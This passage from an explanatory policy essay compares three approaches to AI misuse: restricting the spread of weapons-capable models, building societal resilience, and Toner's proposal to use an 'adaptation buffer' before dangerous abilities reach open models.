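But government offices are slow to adopt new tools, and an attacker needs nobody's approval. Citizens can also use AI, for example to search thousands of official documents for signs of corruption. The argument that AI favors governments is therefore strongest where the state is already capable and its opponents are unarmed, and much weaker in a country like Mali, whose army has struggled against groups with cheap drones. Both predictions come from older cases, and changes in who wins civil conflicts could take decades to show up in the data.

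### The case for restricting the spread

Choussat wants governments to prevent the general release of models that could help people make weapons. His main reason is that a government can later lift a restriction on a harmless model, but nobody can recall a dangerous one from thousands of private computers. He also thinks the chance to restrict models is temporary, because only a handful of companies and countries can build the best ones now. He would start with compulsory testing before release, export controls on chips and better protection against theft, so that governments have these measures ready if the danger grows.

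Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar argument in a strategy for advanced AI. According to Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, they would try to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious people by tracking advanced chips, securing the models' weights and building in safeguards against misuse. Their separate plan for rivalry between great powers relies on each power threatening to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI.

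This argument is most persuasive for a weapon that could kill enormous numbers of people before anyone had a defence. It is reasonable to wait and learn from a new kind of fraud, but not from an epidemic. Restriction also doesn't need to be perfect. If Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb existed, limiting it to a few governments would prevent most of the danger.

The difficulty is getting every capable developer to take part. American rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, and Chinese companies now publish the best open models. As less computing power is needed, enforcement also has to reach further into ordinary businesses and universities.

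The case for restriction would be weaker if open models caught up just as quickly under strict controls as they do now, or if models with a dangerous ability stayed public for years without a rise in harm. The public release of GLM-5.3 has begun such a test for hacking. If successful break-ins at organisations with weak defences, as well as those with strong ones, have not risen noticeably by the end of 2028, the fear of open hacking models will look exaggerated. A few years without a rise in harm would be much weaker evidence about biological weapons, because so few people try to use them.

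### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling a product. They think a measure needs more justification when it responds to harm that is only expected, burdens people who have done nothing wrong or bypasses normal lawmaking.

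They accept that the world has restricted nuclear weapons with some success, but this took inspectors, decades of diplomacy and occasionally military force. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so restricting it depends on a single barrier that may hold for only a few months. If someone then finds a much cheaper way to train models, a country that relied on the barrier will have no other protection.

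Resilience works whichever model an attacker uses. After the first worms spread across the internet and teenagers knocked major shopping sites offline, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing fixes, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend similar protections to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. Against biological attacks, they favour screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials.

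In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controls on who can develop or obtain AI block good uses along with bad ones and get harder to enforce as the number of developers grows. They also urge more adaptation, meaning steps to reduce the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread.

This plan's weakness is that somebody has to carry it out. Any Māori tribe could improve its forts, but a small hospital may have nobody who can replace its old software. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is poor at the patient, coordinated work resilience requires. They think this is partly why restricting a few companies looks tempting. Resilience also offers little to the victims of fake sexual images.

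To test resilience, researchers could follow hospitals that install updates within days, require a second login step and keep good backups. If these hospitals' losses to AI-assisted attacks rose as fast as those of hospitals that neglect their security, the recommended defences would not be working. To test defences against the misuse of germs, trusted experts could try to get past the controls on DNA and materials. If they kept succeeding after suppliers had fixed the known gaps, it would be unwise to rely on those controls.

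### Preparing before a capability spreads

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, but thinks that permanent restrictions would fail and require intrusive surveillance. She distinguishes controls on the most advanced models from controls on a particular ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to build, so the few companies that can afford them are fairly easy to watch. But a particular ability gets cheaper every year after it first appears.

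Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its arrival in models that anyone can get. During this time, we know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could help hospitals and power companies prepare, put new AI tools into widely used security software, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She would also lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities and testing models early enough to identify dangers in advance.

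Defenders' early use of Mythos Preview suggests that a delay can be worthwhile even if attackers eventually get all of these abilities. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* is more pessimistic about delay, arguing that open models have advanced so far that attackers will get the abilities anyway.

Toner and those who favour restriction may disagree less than it sounds. She finds that many of them, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, which she would support. They differ more over what to do when the delay ends. Choussat wants to stop weapons-capable models from spreading at all, while Toner expects them to spread and wants defences ready.

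Toner's plan depends on the buffer lasting longer than it takes to build a defence. PHP's maintainers wrote their main fix in less time than open models take to catch up in hacking. But many servers will never get that fix, and developing a new vaccine or rebuilding a power grid could take years. She warns that AI may advance too fast, that several threats may arrive together, or that a new technique may suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous.

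Her plan would look mistaken if buffers kept ending with little reduction in exposure to attack. For hacking, researchers could count the hospitals and power companies exposed to a new kind of attack when a closed model first manages it, then count again when an open model can do the same. If the second count were nearly as high as the first in several rounds, despite serious spending on defences, the extra months would have helped very little.
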